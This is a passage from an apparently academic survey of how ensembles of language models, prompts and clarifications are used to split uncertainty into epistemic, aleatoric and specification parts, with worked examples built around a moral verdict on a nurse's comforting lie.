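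The ensemble trained on MMLU science questions tended to show more mutual information on held-out science questions than on the other two datasets, although higher mutual information would normally suggest less familiar material. Balabanov and Linander suggest that science questions were harder for this architecture, and that it already knew the material in the other datasets well from pretraining. If so, the disagreement among the copies depended less on which questions the fine-tuning covered than on what the model had learned in their shared pretraining.

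It is also hard to call the LoRA copies posterior samples because their disagreement arises only during training. Since B starts at zero, all five copies begin with exactly the pretrained model's answers, and their mutual information is zero. Before any data arrive, a posterior equals the prior, which here has a positive variance, and it generally narrows as data accumulate.

The mutual information also changes between three and six epochs of training, even though the training set, and therefore the posterior given that set, stays the same. Balabanov and Linander reply that they want the posterior for the whole task, and that early stopping brings the ensemble closer to it than training to the end would. That is a reasonable way to choose a stopping point, but the size of the mutual information still depends partly on training length, so it is safer to compare two questions within one ensemble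 than to read much into a single value.

### Ignorance that every copy shares

Balabanov and Linander give an example of uncertainty that no amount of fine-tuning would remove. The square root of 123456789 has a definite value, but they expect a language model of that generation to spread its probability over many wrong values. They count this uncertainty as aleatoric because the model's architecture may cause it. Copies with the same architecture would share it, so it would appear in expected entropy but not in mutual information.

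Ravanbakhsh and colleagues try to measure how much of a language model's ignorance is of this shared kind. They start from the model's loss, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to the next token in real text. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, E, because text isn't fully predictable. The loss above E is reducible. They show that for a calibrated model, whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, the reducible loss equals the information in the context about the next token that the model doesn't use. They identify this quantity with epistemic uncertainty.

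An ensemble divides the reducible loss in two. Combining the members' predictions gives a pooled prediction, which has a lower loss than the average member unless they all agree. So

average member loss − E = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E).

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the first bracket visible, because it comes from disagreement, and the second invisible. They pool the members' predictions by averaging log probabilities, because the visible part then depends only on the predictions and not on which token came next. Mutual information is nearly the same as the visible part when the members' predictions are close, and it followed a similar trend in their experiments.

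For example, suppose a sentence continues with "wrong" half the time and with "fine" the other half, and two members both give "wrong" a probability of 0.9. Each member has a reducible loss of 0.737 bits. Because the members agree exactly, the visible part of this loss is zero and the invisible part is the full 0.737 bits.

They compared 72 ensembles of public models, from 7 million to 671 billion parameters per member, on web pages collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data. Some members differed only in their random seed, while others came from different releases or model generations. They also trained a family of small models that read text one byte at a time.

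Among models pretrained separately from scratch with different seeds, disagreement accounted for only about 5% to 15% of the estimated reducible loss. The share depends on E, which nobody can observe. For the largest three-seed ensemble, with 9.7 billion parameters per member, the share is 14.4% if E is at the top of the range considered and about 8.7% if it is at the bottom. In both cases, disagreement did not reveal most of the average member's error, even though the members had shared no training.

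Disagreement fell slowly as models grew, roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20 across model families. Making a model ten times larger would thus reduce disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible part fell faster. In the pairs of Qwen models, according to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%, so the visible share of the remaining ignorance grows with size. More training data made little difference after an early stage, and longer context made little difference beyond a moderate length. Disagreement lasted longest on the tokens that were hardest to predict.

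Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider uncertainty about E their most important limitation. This uncertainty affects the estimated share, but not the measured disagreement or its rate of decline. Their data also cannot yet distinguish between two ways of extrapolating the curves to much larger models. They see the growing share as a reason to consider training several models instead of one larger one, although at the sizes they tested, most ensembles still had a higher loss than a single model with the same budget.

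### How much disagreement survives shared training

Fine-tuned copies usually share a pretrained parent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how a shared parent affects disagreement, using their byte-level models of up to 170 million parameters. They copied a model partway through training, then trained both on the same remaining data in different orders. They compared the disagreement between these two models with that between two models trained separately from the start.

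If b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total, the fitted share of disagreement lost is

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Branching a model halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement found between separately trained models. Branching with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82%, but that figure is an extrapolation, because the latest branch tested was 62.5% of the way through. At that point, pairs of parent and branch kept between 25% and 38% of the disagreement. The final weights of parent and branch were also very similar, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

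Fine-tuning usually starts after almost all of the training is done, which is where the formula is least reliable. When b equals T, the formula gives a loss of 85.7%, but the true loss must be 100%, because two copies that share all their training are the same model. The formula therefore probably also understates the loss when b is close to T.

LoRA reduces disagreement further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the parents at the latest branch point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. These pairs disagreed two to four times less than pairs with all weights trainable. Together, the two reductions would leave a LoRA pair with very roughly 6% to 19% of the disagreement between separately trained models. If the same proportions held for the public models, which is untested, LoRA copies would reveal at most a few percent of the reducible loss.

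Higher ranks improved the individual models, but even with a rank of half the model's width, the pairs showed less than half as much disagreement as fully trainable branches. The comparison isn't a clean test of rank, because the adapters also used a different optimizer setup. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Mühlematter and colleagues that found good diversity in LoRA ensembles for classification. That study compared them with other ways of fine-tuning a shared model, so LoRA copies may be diverse compared with other fine-tuned copies but still much more alike than separately pretrained models.

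A developer could try to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding copies for differing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with four of their small models, and disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level. But the individual copies' predictions also got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. Most of the new disagreement came from added mistakes.

These experiments have limits. Each model size had only one parent and one independent comparison model, so the figures could shift with more runs. The largest model kept the highest share of disagreement after the latest branch, so much bigger models may lose less. The copies also continued training on the same kind of text as before, whereas fine-tuning normally switches to a new task.

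### Does disagreement collapse in large models?

Large models might also disagree less for reasons unrelated to how much they know. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and starts with a case that needs only arithmetic. The earlier population of copies, in which half are certain that the nurse's lie was permissible and half are certain that it was wrong, can illustrate it. If each ensemble member is a single copy, the total entropy of one bit is all mutual information. If each member is instead the average of four random copies, the members' entropies average 0.781 bits, so the mutual information drops to 0.219 bits. If each member averages thousands of copies, almost every member's average is nearly even, and the mutual information approaches zero. The copies disagree as much as before, but their disagreement is now within the members,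 so it counts as expected entropy.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide neural network does something like this internally, by averaging over many components that favor different answers. In one experiment, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and made the networks up to 128 times wider. Accuracy stayed around 98%, while the average mutual information fell from 0.040 to 0.010. On pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, mutual information fell from 0.228 to 0.110.

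Kirsch looked for the hidden division by searching one wide network for ten different subsets of its weights that could each still classify digits. The ten subnetworks showed more mutual information on digits than an ensemble of full networks of the same width (0.015 against 0.010), but less on clothing (0.086 against 0.114). The search rewarded the subnetworks for being different, so these results are only weak evidence that the original network had been averaging over them. Kirsch says the results could have other explanations.

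Mutual information remained useful despite falling. In the digit experiment, all its values were lower in the wider networks, but it separated clothing from digits slightly better. It becomes misleading when someone compares values from models of different sizes and takes the lower one as a sign of knowledge.

Kirsch's experiments use images and toy problems, not language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also find that disagreement declines with scale in language models, but they object that Kirsch doesn't consider how much faster the invisible part declines. Their curves also show a more gradual decline than a collapse. If the curves continued to hold, a model a thousand times larger than another in the same public family would still show about 25% to 44% as much disagreement.

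### What agreement among copies says about a moral verdict

None of these experiments tested moral verdicts, so applying their results to the nurse's lie is an inference. Suppose that pretraining and early fine-tuning have left a model 95% confident that the lie was permissible. A researcher then trains five LoRA copies of it on rulings about workplace disputes, none of which involve a comforting lie. Every copy starts at 95%, and the new data may do little to change that. If all five stay at 95%, the expected entropy is 0.286 bits and the mutual information is zero.

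The five copies could differ only in what happened after they separated. If the pretraining data or an earlier round of fine-tuning had made the model too lenient or too strict about lying, all five would have inherited that leaning. On the conventional reading, their agreement means that the model has no epistemic uncertainty about the lie. It does show that chance in the last stage of training didn't change the verdict, but it is weak evidence about whether different pretraining, or a different developer's idea of good behavior, would have changed it.

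Fine-tuned copies sometimes disagree about matters outside their fine-tuning data. Balabanov and Linander's CommonsenseQA ensemble tended to show more mutual information on exam questions than on new questions of the kind it had trained on, though the values for the two sets overlapped considerably. Fine-tuning evidently has side effects on unfamiliar questions, and these can differ between copies. But there is no obvious reason for them to be largest where the earlier training went wrong.

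The inference is also weaker if the fine-tuning data deal directly with the question. Rulings that condemn comforting lies would conflict with the model's earlier leaning, and the copies might end up at different points between the two. Mutual information would then show that the new data had unsettled the verdict without replacing it. The researcher would still have to check whether the disagreement came from too few rulings, the random seeds or training for too long. Retraining with reweighted rulings and stopping at different epochs would help separate these causes.

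A more direct test would use the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, since some include several models pretrained from different seeds. Someone could fine-tune each of these models on the same moral judgments, do the same with several copies of just one of them, and compare the disagreement within each group. If the separately pretrained models disagreed much more about the nurse, the difference would show how much disagreement an ensemble misses when all its members start from one pretrained model. The test would still miss any leaning that comes from the pretraining data, because models that differ only in their seed are trained on the same text.

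## What do differently worded prompts sample?

The members of a prompt ensemble all run on the same weights, unlike fine-tuned copies of a model, whose weights differ, if only slightly. Members of a prompt ensemble therefore can't be draws from a posterior over weights, and their disagreement can't show what another training run would have learned. Researchers use prompt ensembles largely for practical reasons. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains that ensembles over parameter sets are hard to apply to large language models because of their size, so many researchers instead combine answers from different prompts, or from one prompt with different pieces of added information.

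Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, cover both sorts of ensemble with one formula,

p(verdict | question) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ p(verdict | question, θᵢ),

where θᵢ stands for a set of weights in one case and for a prompt in the other. They call the mutual information epistemic in both cases. The algebra allows the substitution, but the label needs more support. Disagreement between prompts is a sign of ignorance only if a better model would give every prompt the same answer, and that depends on how the prompts differ.

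### Four ways in which prompts differ

A *paraphrase* changes the words but not the question. For example, "Was it permissible for the nurse to say that the son had called?" might become "Was it acceptable for the nurse to say that the son had called?" A competent judge would answer both alike, so mutual information across paraphrases measures sensitivity to wording. Better training might remove this sensitivity, which is some reason to call the uncertainty epistemic. But a low value shows only that the model is consistent, and it could be applying the same mistaken rule about lying to every wording. True paraphrases of moral questions are also hard to write, because many words carry a judgment. "She deceived him" describes the same act as "she told him that his son had called", but "deceived" also implies criticism.

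A *clarification* adds a fact that the question left out. The lie looks worse if the dying man had asked his carers always to tell him the truth than if he had asked them to spare him bad news. Disagreement across clarifications measures how much the missing fact matters, and training can't supply that fact. The disagreement isn't a fault, because a competent judge might give opposite verdicts in the two cases.

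*In-context examples* are solved cases placed before the question, from which the model infers its task. It may infer a different standard from three cases in which comforting lies are judged acceptable than from three in which they are judged wrong. How to interpret disagreement between the verdicts depends on how the researcher chose the cases. If the researcher draws each set at random from one pool, the sets resemble the resampled training data that Jain and Bates use, although the model's weights stay fixed. Disagreement then shows how much the verdict depends on which cases were drawn. If the researcher instead picks sets by hand to illustrate different standards, they work more like different instructions.

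Hou and colleagues tested whether changing the examples could stand in for a deep ensemble. They gave GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, five sets of examples and 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. Expected entropy averaged 0.13 for both groups, although on the conventional reading it should have been higher for the ambiguous questions. Its AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.536. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is chance. Total entropy averaged 0.41 for ambiguous questions and 0.50 for clear ones, so roughly 70% of it was disagreement between the example sets. Hou and colleagues conclude that varying the examples doesn't accurately approximate a posterior over parameters.

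Adding a *persona or ethical frame* changes the instruction. A researcher might ask the model to judge by consequences alone in one prompt and as a strict follower of rules in another. A model that follows instructions should then give different verdicts on some cases, and agreement across the prompts could mean that it ignores the frame. Mutual information across these prompts measures how much the verdict depends on the instruction, which isn't evidence of ignorance.

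Prompts of this last kind can enter an ensemble unnoticed. *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features* (2024) measures uncertainty by picking a random system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, for each run. One of its seven prompts describes an assistant that never refuses a request, whatever its morality, and another describes one that always declines unethical or controversial topics. Suppose a model refuses to judge the nurse under the second of these prompts and gives the same 60/40 verdict under the other six. If refusal counts as an answer, the mutual information is 0.592 bits, even though the six prompts that produce a verdict all agree.

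### Learning the weights from labelled cases

Ten equally weighted prompts written by one researcher sample little more than that researcher's writing habits. Prompts can represent a wider population, such as the wordings that real users choose, only if they are collected from that population. In 2024, Tonolini and colleagues proposed Bayesian Prompt Ensembles, which instead take several instructions with the same meaning and learn a weight for each from a small validation set of labelled examples.

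The method is variational inference, here applied to the weights on the prompts. If no prompt has an advantage at the start, the best weights maximize

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₙ ln p(yₙ | xₙ, promptᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ ln(1/wᵢ),

where xₙ is a validation question and yₙ its label. The first part favors prompts under which the model gives the labels high probability. The second part is the entropy of the weights, which keeps the method from putting everything on the leading prompt too soon. The maximum has a simple form: each weight is proportional to the product of the probabilities that the model gives to all the labels under that prompt. This is Bayes' rule, so the weights form a posterior over the prompts on the list.

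Suppose a model is tested with two prompts on 20 validation cases. In every case, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 under the first prompt and 0.7 under the second. The odds in favor of the first prompt are (0.8/0.7)²⁰, or about 14 to 1, which gives it a weight of 0.935. For the nurse's lie, the model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.9 under the first prompt and 0.3 under the second. The mutual information would be 0.296 bits with equal weights, but it is 0.086 bits with the learned weights. After 100 such validation cases, the first prompt would have nearly all the weight and the mutual information would be almost zero, although the two prompts would still produce opposite verdicts.

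An ensemble with learned weights comes closer to the epistemic reading than an unweighted one, because more data would remove the uncertainty about which prompt best predicts the labels. But equal weights are better for measuring how much wording affects the verdict, since learned weights hide most of that effect.

The method is slow because every prompt needs its own pass through the model. Nemani and colleagues trained a second model to predict the spread of answers across prompts in a single pass. The second model ran 11 to 36 times faster on four text-classification tasks.

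A fixed list also limits the posterior to prompts that someone thought of. Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Bayes*, remove this limit by treating the prompt as a parameter that can be any text. Their algorithm samples from the posterior over prompts by having a language model repeatedly propose a revision of the current prompt. Assuming that the proposal and its reverse are equally likely, the algorithm always accepts a revision that raises the product of the prior and the probability of the data, and accepts one that halves this product half the time. After enough steps, it visits prompts about in proportion to their posterior probability. It also works with models whose weights are private. Ross and colleagues argue that prior beliefs are better suited to prompts than to network weights, because people can write down what they think a good instruction looks like. They report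 better accuracy and uncertainty estimates on standard benchmarks.

Both methods need labels, and a label for the nurse's lie would have to be somebody's verdict. It could come from a survey majority, a hospital ethics committee or the developer's written policy, and each source could produce a different posterior over the same prompts. Low mutual information would then mean that the labels had made clear which prompt best reproduces that source's verdicts, though a committee, for example, could still be wrong about comforting lies.

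Labellers who disagree create a further problem. Suppose 100 people judge comforting lies, and 55 answer "permissible" and 45 "wrong". Under one prompt the model always gives "permissible" a probability of 0.8, and under another always 0.2. Each "permissible" label multiplies the odds of the first prompt by four, and each "wrong" label divides them by four. There are ten more "permissible" labels than "wrong" ones, so the final odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Mutual information falls almost to zero and the averaged verdict is 80/20, although the people are split 55/45. Equal weights would have given 50/50, which is much closer. The calculation assumes that one prompt on the list accounts for all the labels, so it treats a divided population as noisy evidence for a single answer. This is an example of the wrong hypothesis spaces MacKay warned about.

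### Clarifications and the reversed labels

Hou and colleagues' method needs a language model to write clarifications of the question, but no labelled cases. It swaps the conventional names, so that disagreement across clarifications counts as aleatoric uncertainty and the remaining entropy as epistemic. They argue that training pushes every member of a deep ensemble toward the true distribution, so any remaining disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge. Clarifications instead push the question toward a single meaning, so if the answers differ, the original question was ambiguous. When the question is already clear, there is nothing to add and the mutual information is zero.

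In the nurse's case, suppose the model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.1 if the man had asked for the truth and 0.9 if he had asked to be spared. If the two versions are weighted equally, the total entropy is one bit, of which 0.531 bits is mutual information and 0.469 bits is expected entropy. Hou and colleagues would call the mutual information aleatoric. Nemani and colleagues would call it epistemic if they treated the two versions as an ordinary prompt ensemble.

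On the AmbigQA questions, disagreement across clarifications detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of the answers to the original question. When Hou and colleagues replaced the generated clarifications with the dataset's own, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the model that wrote the clarifications caused much of the error. In a second dataset, where they had built obvious ambiguities into the instructions, the AUROC was 0.813 with generated clarifications and 0.967 with the dataset's own. When they ran the clarified inputs through a second round of clarification, disagreement dropped sharply, as it should if the first round had resolved most of the ambiguity.

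*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* keeps the reversed labels and shows that the same identity holds for any concave measure of uncertainty, so replacing Shannon entropy with another such measure can't settle which label is right. The method also depends on clarifications that actually resolve an ambiguity. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) uses clarifications that resolve the ambiguity in ambiguous questions but only restate factual ones. Azizi counts disagreement as aleatoric in both cases and links a mainly aleatoric result to asking the user for clarification. That makes sense for "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three answers depending on the branch of government, but not when a model changes its answer because of a restatement, since the user then has nothing to clarify.

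### A split into three terms

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object to calling the remaining entropy epistemic. They imagine a perfect predictor that knows how likely each clarification is and how likely each answer is once the question is clear. If the answer is still random after clarification, the remaining entropy is positive even for this predictor. For example, if someone asks whether a coin will land heads without saying which coin, and every candidate is fair, naming the coin still leaves one bit of entropy. Calling that entropy epistemic would suggest that a better predictor could reduce it, when the predictor is already perfect. The reversed labels work only when the clarified question has one determinate answer, as "What is 2+3?" does.

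Vashurin and colleagues replace the two terms with three. Let P be the true distribution of answers to the question as asked, P_z the true distribution once clarification z has revealed what the user meant, and q the model's prediction. With a logarithmic penalty for wrong predictions, the expected loss is

average of H(P_z) + average of D(P_z‖P) + D(P‖q).

The first term is *residual aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains after clarification. The second is *specification* uncertainty, the expected gain from stating the question more fully. The third is *epistemic* uncertainty, the extra loss that arises because the model differs from the truth. A user can reduce specification uncertainty by clarifying the question, and a developer can reduce epistemic uncertainty by improving the model. If residual uncertainty is too high, the only way to avoid the risk is not to answer.

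Nobody knows P or P_z, so the method estimates the terms with several models and several clarifications. Every model answers every clarified version. If p_mz is the verdict distribution of model m under clarification z, p_m is that model's average over K clarifications, and q is the average over M models, then

H(q) = (1/MK) Σₘ Σ_z H(p_mz) + (1/MK) Σₘ Σ_z D(p_mz‖p_m) + (1/M) Σₘ D(p_m‖q).

This comes from applying the two-term identity twice, once across models and once across clarifications within each model. The three parts estimate residual aleatoric, specification and epistemic uncertainty, in that order. The last is the ordinary mutual information across models. It is zero when there is only one model, but Vashurin and colleagues point out that this means only that a single model can't represent epistemic uncertainty this way.

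They tested the terms on two kinds of underspecified question. CoQAR-U has 1,000 pairs of questions about a passage, where one version of the passage lacks the key information. The AmbigQA test uses 1,141 ambiguous and 830 clear questions. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote five clarifications for each input. One ensemble contained fine-tuned versions of Gemma E2B, a small open model from Google, and another contained four models from different developers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting underspecified inputs.

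| Score | CoQAR-U, Gemma E2B | AmbigQA, Gemma E2B | CoQAR-U, four developers | AmbigQA, four developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Total entropy without clarifications | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The specification term did best in every column, and the other two terms were close to chance. Its advantage over the total entropy of the unclarified answers depended on the dataset. On CoQAR-U, total entropy did nearly as well, and was less than 0.01 behind for the four-developer ensemble. On AmbigQA, total entropy was no better than chance, and detection was possible only with the clarifications. The specification term also did best when Vashurin and colleagues hid parts of images or turned the CoQAR-U passages into speech.

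The residual term can reflect ignorance as well as aleatoric uncertainty. On the well-specified questions, it was the best of the three at detecting wrong answers for the Gemma E2B ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.73 on CoQAR-U and 0.81 on AmbigQA. (Total entropy without clarifications did better, at 0.77 and 0.84.) But those questions have definite answers, so their true residual aleatoric uncertainty should be near zero. The term must have picked up ignorance, probably of the kind that all members share. The estimated epistemic term misses shared ignorance because it compares the models only with each other, whereas the theoretical term compares the model with the truth.

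Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates also depend on the model that writes the clarifications. Specification uncertainty comes out too low if that model leaves out plausible readings and too high if it adds implausible ones. They argue that any such method has this problem, because you can't tell from the answers alone whether they vary because of different readings or by chance. In the nurse's case, the clarifying model might supply only medical details and leave out what the man had asked of his carers, so the specification term would not reflect the most important fact.

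### Separating prompts from models

The same calculation works for any kind of prompt variant, provided that every model answers every prompt. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The chain rule of mutual information divides the disagreement between the two factors:

I(verdict; model, prompt) = I(verdict; model) + I(verdict; prompt | model).

The first term on the right compares the models after averaging each one's answers over the prompts. The other measures how much each model's answers vary with the prompt. Suppose two models judge the nurse's lie under two wordings. The table gives each model's probability of "permissible" under each wording.

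| | "Was it permissible?" | "Was it wrong?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The total entropy is 0.971 bits and the average entropy of the four cells is 0.761 bits, so the mutual information is 0.210 bits. An analyst who treated the four cells as one ensemble would report this figure and might call all of it epistemic. Averaging each model's probabilities over the wordings gives entropies of 0.811 and 0.993 bits, with a mean of 0.902. The models account for 0.971 − 0.902 = 0.069 bits of the mutual information, and the wordings for 0.902 − 0.761 = 0.141 bits.

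The chain rule can also take the prompt first, in which case the wordings account for 0.125 bits and the models for 0.086. Vashurin and colleagues show that when every model receives the same prompts with the same weights, each factor's share is at least as large when it comes second as when it comes first. The difference, 0.017 bits here, equals the mutual information between model and prompt given the verdict. For example, the probability that a "permissible" verdict came from Model A is 75% if the question was "Was it wrong?" and 56% if it was "Was it permissible?" The order matters little in this example, since the wordings contribute 59% of the disagreement when they come first and 67% when they come second.

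The order of the split can matter much more. Suppose Model A gives a probability of 1 that the lie was permissible if the man had asked to be spared bad news, and a probability of 1 that it was wrong if he had asked for the truth. Model B gives the opposite verdicts with the same certainty. Each model averages 50/50 over the two clarifications, so the three-term formula assigns the whole bit to specification. But a user who supplied the missing fact would then get opposite verdicts from the two models. Taking the clarification first assigns the whole bit to the models instead. Computing both orders is therefore safer, and it is particularly important to check how much the models' verdicts differ once the question is clear.

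The meaning of the prompt term in the chain rule depends on how the prompts differ. If they are paraphrases, as in the table, the term measures sensitivity to wording, and calling it specification uncertainty would be a mistake. If they add facts, that name is accurate. If they impose ethical frames, the name is accurate only if a moral question is incomplete until someone names a standard, a view that a relativist might accept and many others would reject.

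A larger design can keep these effects apart by varying each factor separately. With models, clarifications and wordings, the total disagreement is

I(verdict; model) + I(verdict; clarification | model) + I(verdict; wording | model, clarification).

Four models, five clarifications and three wordings of each make 60 cells. If the analyst can only sample answers and takes ten from each cell, a single moral question needs 600 runs, and the finite number of runs adds false disagreement. For two verdicts, the approximation for too few runs gives a total of about 0.071 bits of false disagreement. The wording term gets about 0.048 bits of this because it compares the smallest groups of runs, and the model term gets only about 0.004 bits. A small wording effect in such a study could therefore be a sampling artifact, even when an equally small difference between models is real.

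## What do different model families sample?

Even after we divide disagreement between models and prompts, we still have to decide what the models are a sample of. On the epistemic reading, each model is one plausible predictor, and its weight in the pool's average is its credibility. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) state the assumption behind this reading, which is that some distribution over models averages out to the true distribution of answers. Disagreement within the pool would then measure how much the choice of model matters to someone who doesn't know which one to trust.

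In practice, researchers build a pool from models that developers have released, often only those that are free to download and small enough for their hardware, rather than drawing it from such a distribution. A developer can supply as many members as it has released models, whether that is ten or none. The members also have common sources, because developers train on much of the same public text and some train one model to imitate another's output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is a Qwen model from Alibaba that DeepSeek trained on text from its own R1 model, so it is related to both families.

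### What a pool would need

Hamidieh and colleagues require that the pool cover the plausible answers, that its members not be near copies of one another, and that each member's weight match its credibility. They tried to meet these conditions with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2, IBM's Granite 3.0, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They expected the developers' different data and training methods to provide variety, and weighted the models equally because they considered them similarly accurate.

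The models were about equally accurate at translation, at 91% to 97%. On school mathematics problems, however, accuracy ranged from 35% for Mistral to 69% for Llama, so equal weights are hard to defend there. The other two conditions are harder to check. Hamidieh and colleagues say the five models probably have overlapping pretraining data, and concede that a pool with shared data or architectural biases can underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

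### Comparing answers by similarity

Their method needs only the text that the models generate. It measures the uncertainty of one model at a time, called the reference model. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The calculation has three steps:

- aleatoric term = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the reference model
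- total = 1 − average similarity between an answer from the reference model and one from a random member of the pool
- epistemic term = total − aleatoric term

For a question with fixed verdicts, we can set the similarity to one if two answers give the same verdict and zero if they don't. Suppose three models give "permissible" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 for the nurse's lie. Two answers from the first model differ with probability 0.18, and one of its answers differs from a random answer in the pool with probability 0.553. Its epistemic term is the difference between these probabilities, 0.373, while the other two models each get 0.14. Mutual information has a single value for the whole pool, but this term is larger for the model that differs most from the others. Its average over the three models is 0.218, which equals the variance of their probabilities summed over the two verdicts.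 The average is therefore closely related to mutual information.

For a single model, the epistemic term can be negative. If the reference model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.6 and the pool's average is 0.9, the total is 0.42 and the aleatoric term is 0.48, so the epistemic term is −0.06. The epistemic term is always zero for a model that gives exactly 0.5, whatever the others answer. A low value is therefore informative only when the model is fairly sure of its verdict.

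Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with 100 questions each. They always sampled ten answers per question, either all from the reference model or two from each of the five models. A larger Llama model judged which answers were correct. The AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The table gives averages over the five reference models for six of the tasks, along with accuracy when the most uncertain 10% of questions are left unanswered.

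| Task | AUROC, aleatoric term | AUROC, total | Accuracy at 90% answered, aleatoric term | Accuracy at 90% answered, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.0% | 53.3% |
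| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 74.4% | 74.2% |

Total uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones better than the aleatoric term did on every task. With all tasks combined, its AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.707 for the aleatoric term. When the models answered selectively, using the total also lowered the error rate among answered questions on all ten tasks, averaged over all possible cut-offs. But when they left only 10% of questions unanswered, accuracy rose on four tasks, fell on four and stayed the same on two. When they left 20% unanswered, it rose on eight of the ten.

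The cross-model epistemic term was most useful when the reference model gave the same answer repeatedly. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric term, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic terms than right ones. More samples from the same model didn't help detect these confident mistakes. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from Mistral gave an AUROC of 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87. Noisy copies of the reference model also helped less than models from other developers, which supports the second condition.

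Adding the cross-model term could make the uncertainty estimates worse when some models were more competent than others. On the mathematics problems, it lowered the AUROC for Llama, the most accurate model, from 0.73 to 0.63. Llama's correct answers often differed from the weaker models' wrong ones, and the method counted that disagreement as uncertainty about Llama. The method assumes that the pool averages out to the truth, so this happens whenever only a minority of the models is right.

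Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic term's AUROC was higher on tasks where the models answered the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72 across tasks) and lower where they succeeded on different ones (−0.72). They explain that the term works when there is one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, because competent models converge on the correct one. On a summarization task, good summaries could differ from one another, so disagreement was a poor sign of error. The same would apply to a moral question with more than one defensible verdict.

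### Entropy across developers

*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters the models' sampled answers by meaning. Its measure, Collaborative Entropy, adds the average entropy of the models to the weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each model to the pool's mean. This sum equals the total entropy if the weights are equal, but generally doesn't if they differ, because the first term ignores the weights.

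Sun and colleagues prefer this divergence to the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is asymmetric. But its weighted average over the members is the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *CUSP* (2026) also uses for pools of models that process both images and text. The average is therefore an existing quantity under a new name, and the experiments with equal weights are best read as tests of total entropy.

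Sun and colleagues used 200 TriviaQA questions. With Llama and Qwen models, Collaborative Entropy had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.670 for the average semantic entropy and 0.661 for the divergence alone. When they added Mistral, the figures rose to 0.772, 0.687 and 0.716. The gain without Mistral is too small to mean much. Their results also list the average entropy as a component of the measure, with AUROCs of 0.666 and 0.673, although they say it should equal the average semantic entropy. The gain with Mistral is larger, but adding Mistral also lowered the reported accuracy from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the two pools of models were scored on different sets of mistakes.

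On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Collaborative Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.878 with three models but only 0.811 with six, two from each of the three families. These AUROCs are unreliable, though, because the individual models answered only 7.5% to 15% of the 200 questions correctly.

Researchers can also trim a pool of models for each question. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025) propose MUSE, a method for yes/no predictions. They run each model ten times and resample the results to get a range of predicted probabilities. MUSE starts with the most confident prediction and adds others in order of confidence. Once the subset reaches a minimum size, the greedy version stops if the next prediction would raise disagreement, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, by more than a set tolerance. MUSE then averages the chosen predictions to get its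 answer.

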